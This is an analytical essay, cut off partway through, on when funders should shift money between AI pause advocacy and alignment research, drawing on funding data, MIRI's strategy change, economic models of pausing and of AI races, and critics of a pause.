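# When to move resources between AI pause advocacy and alignment research

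## The choice between prevention advocacy and alignment work

Superintelligent AI is AI that would vastly outperform people at every intellectual task. The leading AI companies are trying to build it. Many researchers, and the chief executives of several of those companies, have said publicly that human extinction from AI is a risk worth guarding against. People who want to lower that risk mostly do either prevention advocacy or alignment work. Prevention advocacy is work to get governments, companies or the public to halt, ban or slow the development of superintelligent AI. Its main form is pause advocacy, which aims for a halt. Alignment work is technical research meant to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Both draw on the same donors and some of the same people, so a funder has to decide how much to put into each and when to change the split.

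The AI race makes it hard for funders to decide when to move resources. A company or country is racing when it builds stronger AI faster than it would like to because it expects a rival to get there first. Suppose two companies would each prefer to spend another year on safety tests. If only one waits, it loses customers and investors to the other, and the world still gets a system without the extra tests, so neither waits. A race leaves alignment researchers less time, which makes a delay more valuable, but it also gives every competitor a reason to refuse one.

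### What a grant or a working year buys

In one small advocacy project, PauseAI (2025), a volunteer movement that campaigns for a halt, set out to raise €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026. The monthly payment is meant to enable someone with a few free hours at weekends to lead a local chapter.

Funding for advocacy staff mostly pays for meetings with lawmakers. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, had one employee in Canada, who had no previous experience in policy. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour) reports that this person briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and that several parliamentary hearings on AI risk followed. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) covers December 2024 to January 2026, when the whole organisation had fewer than 15 people. In that period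 they briefed more than 200 parliamentarians, signed up more than 110 British lawmakers as supporters and prompted two debates in the House of Lords. The signatures show a little less support for a ban than they seem to, because the British statement warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security but calls only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

With $50m a year, Miotti and colleagues would hire about 18 people to brief the US Congress, spend some $16m on advertising and repeat the British campaign in the other G7 countries. They estimate that this budget would give them about a 10% chance of winning an international ban, and that $500m would raise the chance to about 30%. They admit that these estimates, which appear in an appeal to donors, come mostly from gut feeling.

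Alignment funding pays for researchers and computing power. The largest grant so far went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a base of $108m and a further $52m that depends on hiring and computing needs. The computing is for AI systems that do part of the theoretical reasoning and for small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution would also count evidence that alignment is hard as a result, and advocates could use that evidence. Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they have bad aims, is expected to receive more than $70m over two years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). FAR.AI secured over $30m in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder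 Support* (2026).

The price of one person's time is harder to estimate. The training organisation BlueDot Impact gives grants to people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. Its 95 grants by November 2026 averaged just under $60,000, based on totals in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an ongoing survey of donors by Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals.

### How much money there is, and who gets it

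Manifund gives the following totals for the larger funders of AI safety as of November 1, 2026. The last column matters because several of the 2026 figures are targets or guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | its staff's own projection |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate; the foundation has published no list of grants |
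| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | a target in hiring material, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | a stated maximum |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | a goal in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | private communication |

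Including five smaller funders, the rows add up to roughly $570m for 2025 and $1.85bn for 2026. Both sums are somewhat too high, since one funder's grant to another can appear twice. The field's funding has still probably tripled in a year, and more than half of it comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving itself counts $168m for 2024 and $351m for 2025, and is on track for over $1bn in 2026. Its count covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people), a narrower scope than Manifund's $409m.

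The split of this money between research and advocacy is much less certain. In a review of the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, Dickens cites a quick estimate that work to get safety measures adopted, including communications, receives less than 10% of what all research receives. He also cites a count of LinkedIn profiles that found three AI governance researchers for every advocate. But he says he made no serious attempt to measure research against policy and advocacy. The estimate also predates most of the 2026 money. It covers advocacy for all kinds of safety rules, so the share for prevention advocacy alone should be smaller.

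Public funding records do not settle the matter. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns about $29m of that fund's $34m to AI but does not separate laboratories from campaigns. AI assigned most of the cause labels in Manifund's *Trace*, a database of about 4,900 grants, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. Some organisations would be hard for anyone to label. For example, a team that studies how inspectors could verify a worldwide halt does research, but its purpose is prevention. The donors' records also leave out spending by AI companies, which fund a good deal of safety research and, in Dickens' judgment, spend their policy money mostly on opposing regulation.

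Individual budgets are consistent with the rough estimate. PauseAI UK (2026) reported that it had no money secured beyond the middle of the year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the best-known groups calling for a halt. In its fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025), it put its median budget for 2026 at $8m, one-twentieth of Resolution's single grant.

### When to move effort, and when to stop AI

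The question of when to move effort between advocacy and research is easily confused with the question of what level of capability AI development should stop at. The second question is for governments and developers, and its answer determines what companies may build. Dickens sketches a possible rule under which companies must stop training bigger systems when a certain warning sign occurs, until they have put certain safeguards in place. The warning signs come from tests on the AI models, such as whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep running there.

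Funders and researchers decide when to move resources between advocacy and alignment work, and that budget decision depends on how they expect rival AI developers and legislators to act. A donor may believe that the companies should have stopped a year ago and still give everything to alignment, because she expects no government to make them stop. Another may think today's systems are harmless and still pay for advocacy now, because treaties take years to negotiate. New test results matter to either donor's budget only to the extent that they change how much time is left or what is politically possible.

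### MIRI's turn from research to advocacy

Advocates worry that, because the AI race seems unstoppable, funders will stop supporting a pause and fund research aimed at making the outcome safer instead. MIRI moved in the opposite direction, from alignment research to advocacy.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had changed course before its 2023 shift to advocacy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In 2017 it began a new, engineering-heavy research programme. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, wrote that this programme had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for something better. In 2023 its first objective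 became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Communications would serve that objective, and research would probably rank below both.

In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, chief executive Malo Bourgon (2024) gave two reasons for the institute's shift towards advocacy. MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope in public persuasion. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, which added to the pessimism from the earlier research failure. Meanwhile, the public took an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* more seriously than MIRI had predicted, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking attendees for their probability of doom. MIRI's *April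 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeats both reasons and adds that the new hope in agreements between governments is only relative. Bourgon thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", and every other plan he knew of even less likely to. MIRI's case therefore rested on a comparison between two poor prospects, and it could have held even if advocacy had looked nearly hopeless.

A footnote to the update records a dissenting view within MIRI that research was the institute's comparative advantage, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and company decision-makers would do more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. A commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical work.

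The move also took time and money. Replying to a forum post by Roko (2024), a member of MIRI's communications team said the shift was much of the reason MIRI had looked quiet that year. When MIRI next asked for donations, at the end of 2025, it did not know how many of its previous funders would support the new work. It sought $6m and later reported raising $3.4m, including matching funds. By then it had about seven people in communications, a governance team, and a little remaining alignment research. MIRI reported that its talks with policymakers had become more productive and that members of Congress said Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book had influenced them, though it could not yet tell how much of this would lead to action.

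Bourgon's update explains why MIRI moved, but it doesn't specify what evidence would make the institute move back. MIRI also hadn't written down beforehand what would make it move in the first place. More than two years passed between Soares's verdict and the new strategy. A rule might have shortened that gap, but hardly anyone in 2020 would have thought to list the public's reaction to a magazine article as an indicator.

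### A rule fixed in advance

The alternative to judging each case as it comes is a threshold rule, which is set in advance and changes an allocation when a specified measurement or estimate crosses a specified value. Funders already use something like it within single grants. For example, Resolution gets its last $52m only if conditions on hiring and computing are met.

One argument for extending the practice to a whole budget is that the same day's news can support opposite decisions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a permanent ban on superintelligence on September 3, 2026, the same day OpenAI released a new model, Astra. A grantmaker deciding that evening could have justified spending more on advocacy because politicians were listening, or less because the companies plainly were not.

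Many separate judgments can also add up to a budget that nobody chose. SFF expected one of the three tracks in its 2026 round to recommend between $2m and $4m, but Manifund reports that the track recommended $31m and became the largest. Those grants may have been excellent, but no one had decided beforehand that the track should get half the money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes a shortage of people to vet how the money already on offer is spent. That shortage also leaves little time to revisit the overall split whenever a proposal arrives.

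Miotti and colleagues complain that people working on AI risk seldom write down what success would mean, and so judge it afterwards with whatever reasoning suits them, which makes failure easy to explain away. ControlAI tries to avoid this by counting results, such as how many lawmakers speak publicly about extinction after a briefing. But a count can rise while a ban gets no nearer. A threshold rule has the same weakness, and people following one are also slow to recognise an opportunity that was not foreseen when the rule was written. Case-by-case judgment can be very fast. Coefficient Giving, for example, approved $10m for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. This is a reason to decide individual grants by judgment and use the rule to divide resources between advocacy and alignment work.

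Suppose a single fund supplies all the field's money, so no other donor can fill a gap it leaves. Of its $100m a year, it spends $30m on advocacy and $70m on alignment. These figures are illustrative, and the advocacy share is probably far larger than the real one. The fund's rule for moving money between the two has to settle five things.

1. Indicators. Some will be race indicators, observable quantities that show how hard companies or countries are competing to build stronger AI, such as the time between major releases. Others will track politics, such as the number of legislators who back a halt. The fund must also name where each number comes from, or its staff will argue about that instead.
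2. Thresholds. The fund needs an estimate of whether more advocacy can still change the probability of effective delay, meaning a halt or slowdown long enough, and wide enough in coverage, to change the chance of a good outcome. The exit threshold is the value of that estimate below which the fund withdraws effort.
3. The size of the move. "Shift toward alignment" could mean $5m or all $30m.
4. Review dates. These tell the staff when to take the readings and, just as usefully, when to leave the budget alone. They are also the time to correct the rule itself.
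5. A way back. The re-entry threshold, at which advocacy money returns, should be higher than the exit threshold. If the two were equal, a small wobble in the estimate would send money out in one quarter and back in the next.

The size of the move matters because the two budgets are unequal. In the illustrative fund, $10m is a third of the advocacy budget but only a seventh of the alignment budget. Moving all the advocacy money to alignment would raise alignment spending by 43%. Paying for ControlAI's $50m plan would take $20m from alignment, even if every other advocacy group lost its grant.

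## Comparing the next dollar in advocacy with the next dollar in alignment

The illustrative fund should spend its next dollar where it most raises the chance of a good outcome. The marginal return is the change in that chance from the next unit of money or labour, and it can differ a lot from what a budget has achieved so far. For example, a successful campaign may already have won over every legislator who was open to persuasion. A research programme that has failed for years may need only one more experiment to produce a useful result.

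### The basic condition

Let p be the probability of effective delay. Let a1 be the chance of a good outcome if that delay happens, and a0 the chance if it doesn't. A good outcome means, at a minimum, that humanity survives and keeps control of AI. Its total probability is

p·a1 + (1 − p)·a0

Advocacy works by raising p. When a little probability moves from "no delay" to "delay", the total gains a1 and loses a0 on that amount. Writing Δ for "change in", the value of advocacy is

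Δp·(a1 − a0)

Alignment work improves the odds within each case. Its value is the average of the two improvements, weighted by how likely each case is:

p·Δa1 + (1 − p)·Δa0

The next dollar should go to advocacy if Δp·(a1 − a0) is the larger amount, and to alignment if it is the smaller.

Suppose the staff of the illustrative fund put p at 10%, a1 at 80% and a0 at 40%. The total chance of a good outcome is then 44%. They think another $10m of advocacy would raise p by 0.18 percentage points, which would raise the total chance by 0.18 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.072 points. They think the same $10m in alignment would add 0.02 points to a1 and 0.05 to a0. It would add less to a1 because researchers with extra years would probably have found most of the same results anyway. The total chance would then rise by 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.047 points, so the gain from advocacy is about 50% larger.

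The break-even rise in p, at which the two gains are equal, is 0.047 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.12 points. If the staff estimated that $10m of advocacy would raise p by only 0.1 points, the money should go to alignment.

### A low probability and a low marginal return

Suppose bad news leads the staff to cut p from 10% to 2%. In these illustrative figures, the break-even point hardly changes, so the cut doesn't necessarily mean that advocacy money is wasted.

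| Illustrative case | Gain from $10m of alignment (points) | Break-even rise in p (points) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 10%, a1 − a0 = 40 points | 0.047 | 0.12 |
| p = 2%, a1 − a0 = 40 points | 0.049 | 0.12 |
| p = 50%, a1 − a0 = 40 points | 0.035 | 0.09 |
| p = 10%, a1 − a0 = 20 points | 0.047 | 0.24 |
| p = 10%, a1 − a0 = 10 points | 0.047 | 0.47 |

The probability of a pause, p, has little effect on the comparison because it only weights the two alignment gains. If $10m of advocacy would still add 0.18 points to p when p is 2%, advocacy is still the better use of the money, so a pause being unlikely is not enough reason to switch to alignment.

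A low chance of a pause may be evidence that the next dollar spent on advocacy would achieve little, but this depends on why the chance is low. A legislature might have a 2% chance of backing a halt because nearly all its members have heard the argument and rejected it, or because hardly anyone has put the argument to them. Another round of briefings would achieve little in the first case and perhaps a great deal in the second.

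The answer also depends on how advocacy spending changes the odds of delay. Suppose every $10m multiplies those odds by 1.02, whatever their starting level. That produces the illustrative 0.18 points at p = 10% but only 0.04 at p = 2%, which is well below the break-even, and the fund should have switched once p fell below about 6.5%. On this assumption, a falling p justifies moving the money, but only because Δp falls too. The fund should ask its staff to estimate Δp directly and explain why it has changed.

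ControlAI's gut-feeling estimates are a 10% chance of a ban for $50m a year and a 30% chance for $500m a year. Between those two budgets, each extra $10m a year adds about 0.44 percentage points. If the campaign had to run for four years, each extra $10m spent would add about 0.11 points, slightly less than the illustrative break-even. The first $50m a year adds 2 points for each $10m a year. So even a donor who believed ControlAI's figures would have a clear case for funding the smaller budget but a close call on most of the larger one.

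In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) funds pause advocacy even though he agrees with critics who call a pause infeasible, writing, "I don't think it's going to work." He puts the chance of doom at around 50% and thinks that if humanity survives, it will be through luck. He doesn't expect moderate regulation or alignment research to work either, and he considers pause advocacy the least bad plan he has heard.

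Dickens thinks the gains from alignment research are so small that advocacy can do more good even if Δp is small. He also has reasons to think Δp is larger than p would suggest. He considers policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research. PauseAI US, which received most of his donations the previous year, runs letter-writing campaigns to members of Congress, and he knew of nobody else doing this. He also backs weaker measures, such as monitoring of computing power, partly because they would make a later shutdown easier.

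His position is coherent, but he offers little evidence for his ranking. He says he has no strong argument for it and that it "just seems true". In an earlier post, *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he preferred policy work because alignment research would quite probably not be finished before superintelligent AI arrived. This is the same mistake as dismissing advocacy because p is low, since research that will probably not be finished in time can still have a high marginal return.

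### What a delay is worth

The break-even is much more sensitive to a1 − a0, the amount by which delay improves the chance of a good outcome. With the illustrative alignment gains, advocacy stays ahead only if that improvement exceeds 26 percentage points. The staff's estimate of how much a delay would help therefore matters more than their estimate of how likely a delay is.

A pause could help mainly because safety research takes time. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that the time available still matters even if AI systems do most of the alignment work. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself. Dickens adds that a pause gives people time to deal with problems that alignment research doesn't address, such as misuse and the gradual loss of human influence. If he is right, a1 − a0 is larger than a study of alignment alone would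 suggest.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models what an AI company could do with the time between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually every mental task. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed.

The company divides a growing supply of computing power among its customers, research to make its AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of safety knowledge, S, which protects against every later model. The danger is a hazard, the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI if they haven't already. At any moment it equals

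(danger of running the current model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. The danger of running an AI system accumulates for as long as the company runs it. The danger of moving to a stronger system depends on how much capability rises, and in this model how fast it rises makes no difference. Slowing down therefore adds danger unless the company learns something in the meantime.

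A regulator then sets a risk ceiling, a maximum hazard of about 1.6% a month for each of three leading companies. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from just running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the company would have to halve it about 5.8 times. If the company put all its computing into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months.

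The regulator also sets a deadline for each level of capability, 12 months after it would have arrived at full speed, because a rival would catch up if it took longer. The company therefore has 30 months in total, and 17.2 months is within that limit. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

Gan describes one policy that can meet both. For the first 12 months, the company freezes capability and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Customers get nothing until month 30. The policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is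 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. At the assumed productivity, it is 2%.

### Where Gan's figures come from

A fall from 75% to 8% would make a1 − a0 about 67 points, far more than the illustrative fund's 40. But the 75% is an input, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also takes from that example the judgment that strict outside safety assessments would cut the risk to about 40%. Gan treats those assessments as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce the fall from 75% to 40%, a month of safety research at the usual level must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. The model therefore assumes, based on an opinion, that a year of delay helps a great deal. Gan acknowledges that the magnitudes are judgments and that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

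Other forecasters give much lower estimates. Gan cites a 25% estimate of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If a donor puts the risk at 10%, a delay can reduce it by at most 10 percentage points, but the same limit applies to alignment work. If every risk estimate is lower by the same proportion, the gains from both kinds of work fall by that proportion and the break-even point doesn't change. General pessimism about AI is therefore a reason to give more money to the whole field, but much less of a guide to how to divide it.

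Gan's results also depend heavily on what companies do during the pause. If they keep safety research at its usual 5% of computing, and their computing supply stops growing, a year's pause at the start leaves a 40% risk (the figure Gan assumed). If they move their capability researchers' computing into safety for that year, the risk is 15%. The companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models a company that takes computing from customers for safety research without delaying capability. The risk still falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. A good part of the benefit in the headline result therefore comes from doing more safety research, which in principle doesn't require a pause. Advocates who win a pause without any commitment to safety research would reduce the risk much less than the headline figures suggest.

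Timing matters too. In Gan's model, an extra month of waiting is worth

(knowledge gained that month × hazard still to come) − hazard of waiting

Here "hazard still to come" is the sum of all later monthly hazards, 1.386 at the start. (A total hazard H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so 1.386 corresponds to 75%.) At the usual level of safety research, the first month of waiting lowers total hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. This benefit then declines and turns negative just before month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. Advocates who secure a short halt at that point would slightly raise total hazard.

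The case for delay is weakest if safety research achieves nothing. Gan works through several policies on that assumption:

- Capping the share of computing used for capability research, so that development takes an extra year, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points.
- Making companies use older models for their AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the added time comes late, when the models are most dangerous.
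- Pausing for 12 months at the start lowers it by 4.7 points. The company's computing keeps growing during the pause, so afterwards it spends less time at each dangerous level. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8.

Believing that alignment research is hopeless is therefore not enough reason for donors to fund a temporary pause. If nobody learns anything during the delay, a1 − a0 is at most about 5 points in these examples, and the illustrative fund would break even at close to a full point of p if its alignment gains stayed the same. Since hopeless research would have no such gains, it might make sense to fund neither research nor a temporary pause, or to campaign for a permanent ban. Dickens avoids this problem because he wants a ban that lasts until someone proves superintelligent AI safe.

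### How much delay modest policies would buy

Advocates may win something much smaller than a year's halt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which companies could not use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. This is pacing, which deliberately slows AI development without stopping it.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide ranges, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait. If it kept this up throughout the period of rapid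 progress, the estimated delays would be about 2 and 4 weeks respectively. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by an estimated 2 or 3 days, although Lifland thinks the modelling slightly underestimates this.

Gan's formula gives a rough idea of what such delays might be worth. If all of the extra 3.5 to 5 months came at the start, when time is most valuable, and companies kept safety research at its usual level, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to between 60% and 64%. With a1 − a0 at only 11 to 15 points, the illustrative fund would have to raise p by 0.3 to 0.4 points to break even. Each dollar would have to raise the chance of a waiting period by about three times as much as it would need to for a long halt. That may well be possible, since the head of a leading company is already asking for the rule.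 But his support also makes the rule more likely to pass without the fund's money, and the fund should count only the difference its money makes.

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A slowdown that long would outlast the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a1 − a0 is small for delays of a few months and becomes large only for long ones. A campaign for a waiting period would then be worth funding mostly as a step towards a longer slowdown.

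### Arguments that delay does harm

Some critics think a1 is lower than a0, in which case successful advocacy makes a good outcome less likely. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made several arguments of this kind in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023).

One argument against a pause is that it would make alignment research worse. Researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems, and a pause would confine them to existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. Belrose compared this with the years before 2020, when the field had no powerful general systems to study and produced theory that mostly proved useless. The argument is weaker now because researchers would spend a pause studying much stronger models. Gan reports Amodei's view that safety researchers can get much more done with current models than with those of a few years earlier.

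Gan also tests what happens if safety research improves as AI does. Even if it becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, an immediate one-year pause is still best and cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 60 percentage points. If half of the early knowledge also goes out of date, starting the pause in month 9 is better, but only by 3 points. Timing matters much more if research on today's models would teach almost nothing about later ones, which is closer to what Belrose feared.

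Belrose's argument about hardware is harder to dismiss. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so developers could make a sudden leap once it ended. She calculated that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, a 16-fold improvement in ten years. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of the 2023 debate, explains that this might be dangerous because gradual progress lets people find and fix problems in fairly simple systems, and a pause would replace it with sudden progress.

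By Belrose's figures, each dollar would buy only about 1.3 times as much computing after a one-year pause. But companies also keep buying chips, and Gan assumes that their total computing quadruples in a year. In Gan's model, catching up quickly helps because the company spends less time running dangerous models. This result assumes that doing the same development twice as fast is no more dangerous in total, and Gan says it could reverse if danger rises faster than speed. Nobody has evidence that settles whether it does, and the question matters most for long pauses.

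Belrose also distinguished the pause that advocates would choose from the one that governments would adopt. She expected a real pause to leave out some countries. Researchers who cared least about safety would then move to work for laboratories there, and other developers would go underground. The illustrative fund can include this possibility by adding a partial pause to the formula. Let q be the probability of a partial pause that does harm, and a2 the chance of a good outcome after one. Advocacy is then worth

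Δp·(a1 − a0) + Δq·(a2 − a0)

Suppose a2 is 30%, ten points worse than with no pause. If the illustrative $10m that adds 0.18 points to p also adds 0.25 points to q, the gain from advocacy falls from 0.072 to 0.047 points and its advantage over alignment disappears. A fund that believes this should favour campaigns that insist on wide coverage, even if they are less likely to win anything.

In November 2026 the same worry came up in an argument about whether companies should stop on their own. The economics writer Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argued that safety precautions are expensive and that companies can afford them only while they have a lead. If the leaders paused, their rivals would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

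Geoffrey Irving (2026), who runs Resolution, replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company could limit how much of its lead it loses by pausing conditionally. It would move its researchers to alignment and product work, then resume training if no rivals followed. Irving concedes that companies wouldn't necessarily agree to a conditional pause more readily, since they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. Alexander's original criticism was also limited to campaigns that focus on getting companies to stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports advocacy for a global pause.

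Belrose also opposed a global pause, because she thought enforcing one would require a world authority powerful enough to become a permanent tyranny. Carlsmith shares some of this concern. He worries that international restraint would concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage, and that clumsy efforts could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. He still concludes that people should try hard to build the ability to slow AI down, in case stronger evidence of danger appears.

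Anyone who counts tyranny as a bad outcome would subtract its probability from a1. In the illustrative case, advocacy loses its advantage if about one in six of the delays that would have gone well leads to tyranny instead, which lowers a1 from 80% to about 66%. This argument against advocacy is much stronger for someone who thinks AI is already fairly safe. If the risk without delay is only 2%, a pause can reduce it by at most 2 percentage points, and even a small chance of tyranny outweighs that.

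*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted by the pseudonymous writer wolajacy on November 30, 2026, makes a different case against pausing. It argues that AI progress depends on cheaper chips and rising investment, and that investment depends on momentum. A pause would break that momentum and frighten investors, probably bringing on an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress in which only the slow improvement of chips would continue. The post also claims that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

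Katja Grace had already answered this worry a few weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, because people won't forget about such a valuable technology, and that regulating too little would be vastly worse than regulating too much. She compares the opposing view to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

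Investors might well take years to return, but that would only make the delay longer. The argument counts against advocacy only if the stop is permanent or the extra years themselves do great harm, for example because people die of diseases that AI could have cured. If a permanent stop is as bad as extinction, the illustrative fund should prefer alignment once more than about one in six otherwise successful delays would become permanent. A donor who cares mainly about survival would barely count a permanent stop as a loss.

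The winter argument also conflicts with the hardware argument. Belrose expected developers to rush ahead after a pause, with better chips and plenty of ambition, while wolajacy expects them to struggle to raise money. A funder can give some weight to both, but shouldn't subtract the full harm of each from the same a1.

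## What race intensity says about each kind of work

A more intense AI race changes every term in the comparison of returns, so it rarely supports the common conclusion that a pause is hopeless and the money should go to alignment. A race makes companies less willing to hold back on their own, which lowers the probability of delay, p, and may lower Δp, the amount that extra advocacy adds to p. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that countries racing to superintelligence would also have less time for alignment, would take money and people away from safety research and would find it harder to cooperate on it. That lowers a0, the chance of a good outcome without a delay, and so makes a delay more valuable. The shorter time also reduces what an alignment grant can achieve, since a three-year project is worth little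 if only two years remain. A visible race can also frighten the public into demanding limits, which would raise Δp again.

Experts regard racing as dangerous. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, with each expert seeing the others' anonymous reasoning. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the most severe. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations carried on as usual. With practical safeguards in place, their average estimate fell to 10% or less, while five other risks stayed above 10%. The panel apparently thought fairly ordinary measures could remove much of the danger from racing. The illustrative fund can't use the 16.6% in its formula, however, because the study counted a million deaths or a $100bn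 loss as catastrophic, which is far short of human extinction.

### When companies would slow down without a law

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit. At every moment, each company picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances on its own at a steady speed g, which is slower than racing. There is no risk of disaster until one company's AI becomes more capable than safety knowledge can handle. After that, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Until a disaster happens, a company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

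In the pacing equilibrium, the trailing company races and the leader slows down. The leader may first go some way past the safety line, but then it stops and waits for its rival or for safety knowledge to catch up. Once the companies are level and on the line, both advance at speed g. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader never waits.

Whether this can last depends on the effective hazard, h, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as damaging as the real, changing risk does.

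- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), both companies race, and they cannot keep to the safety line for good. If they also care little enough about distant profits, permanent racing is the only possible outcome from a level start on the line.
- If h lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

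The lower limit is the extra profit growth both companies get from racing together instead of pacing together. The upper limit is the growth a leader gives up if it slows while its rival races regardless. For example, let α be 2, β be 1 and h be 0.3. If safety knowledge advances at half racing speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so the companies race. If it advances at nine-tenths racing speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and universal racing stops being an equilibrium.

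Alignment research can therefore make a voluntary slowdown more likely, a benefit the basic condition leaves out. In the illustrative fund, $10m of alignment work raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.047 points. If it also raised p by 0.05 points, it would add another 0.02, for a total of 0.067, nearly matching the 0.072 from advocacy.

The middle range matters most to advocates. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, both companies would earn more by pacing, but a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced. Each company therefore races because it expects the other to. A credible agreement could easily end such a race, so Δp might be high. In the low-hazard range the companies would also race, but no agreement between them would hold, and only an outside rule could slow them. An observer couldn't distinguish the two cases by the companies'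 speed.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can hide its internal models has time to build a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the middle range, if the risk never rises above the upper limit, pacing survives only when that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could help by revealing progress earlier. The model assumes that both companies know the risk and agree on it, which real AI companies don't.

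### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The study recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid 1.4 units more whatever the rival did. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

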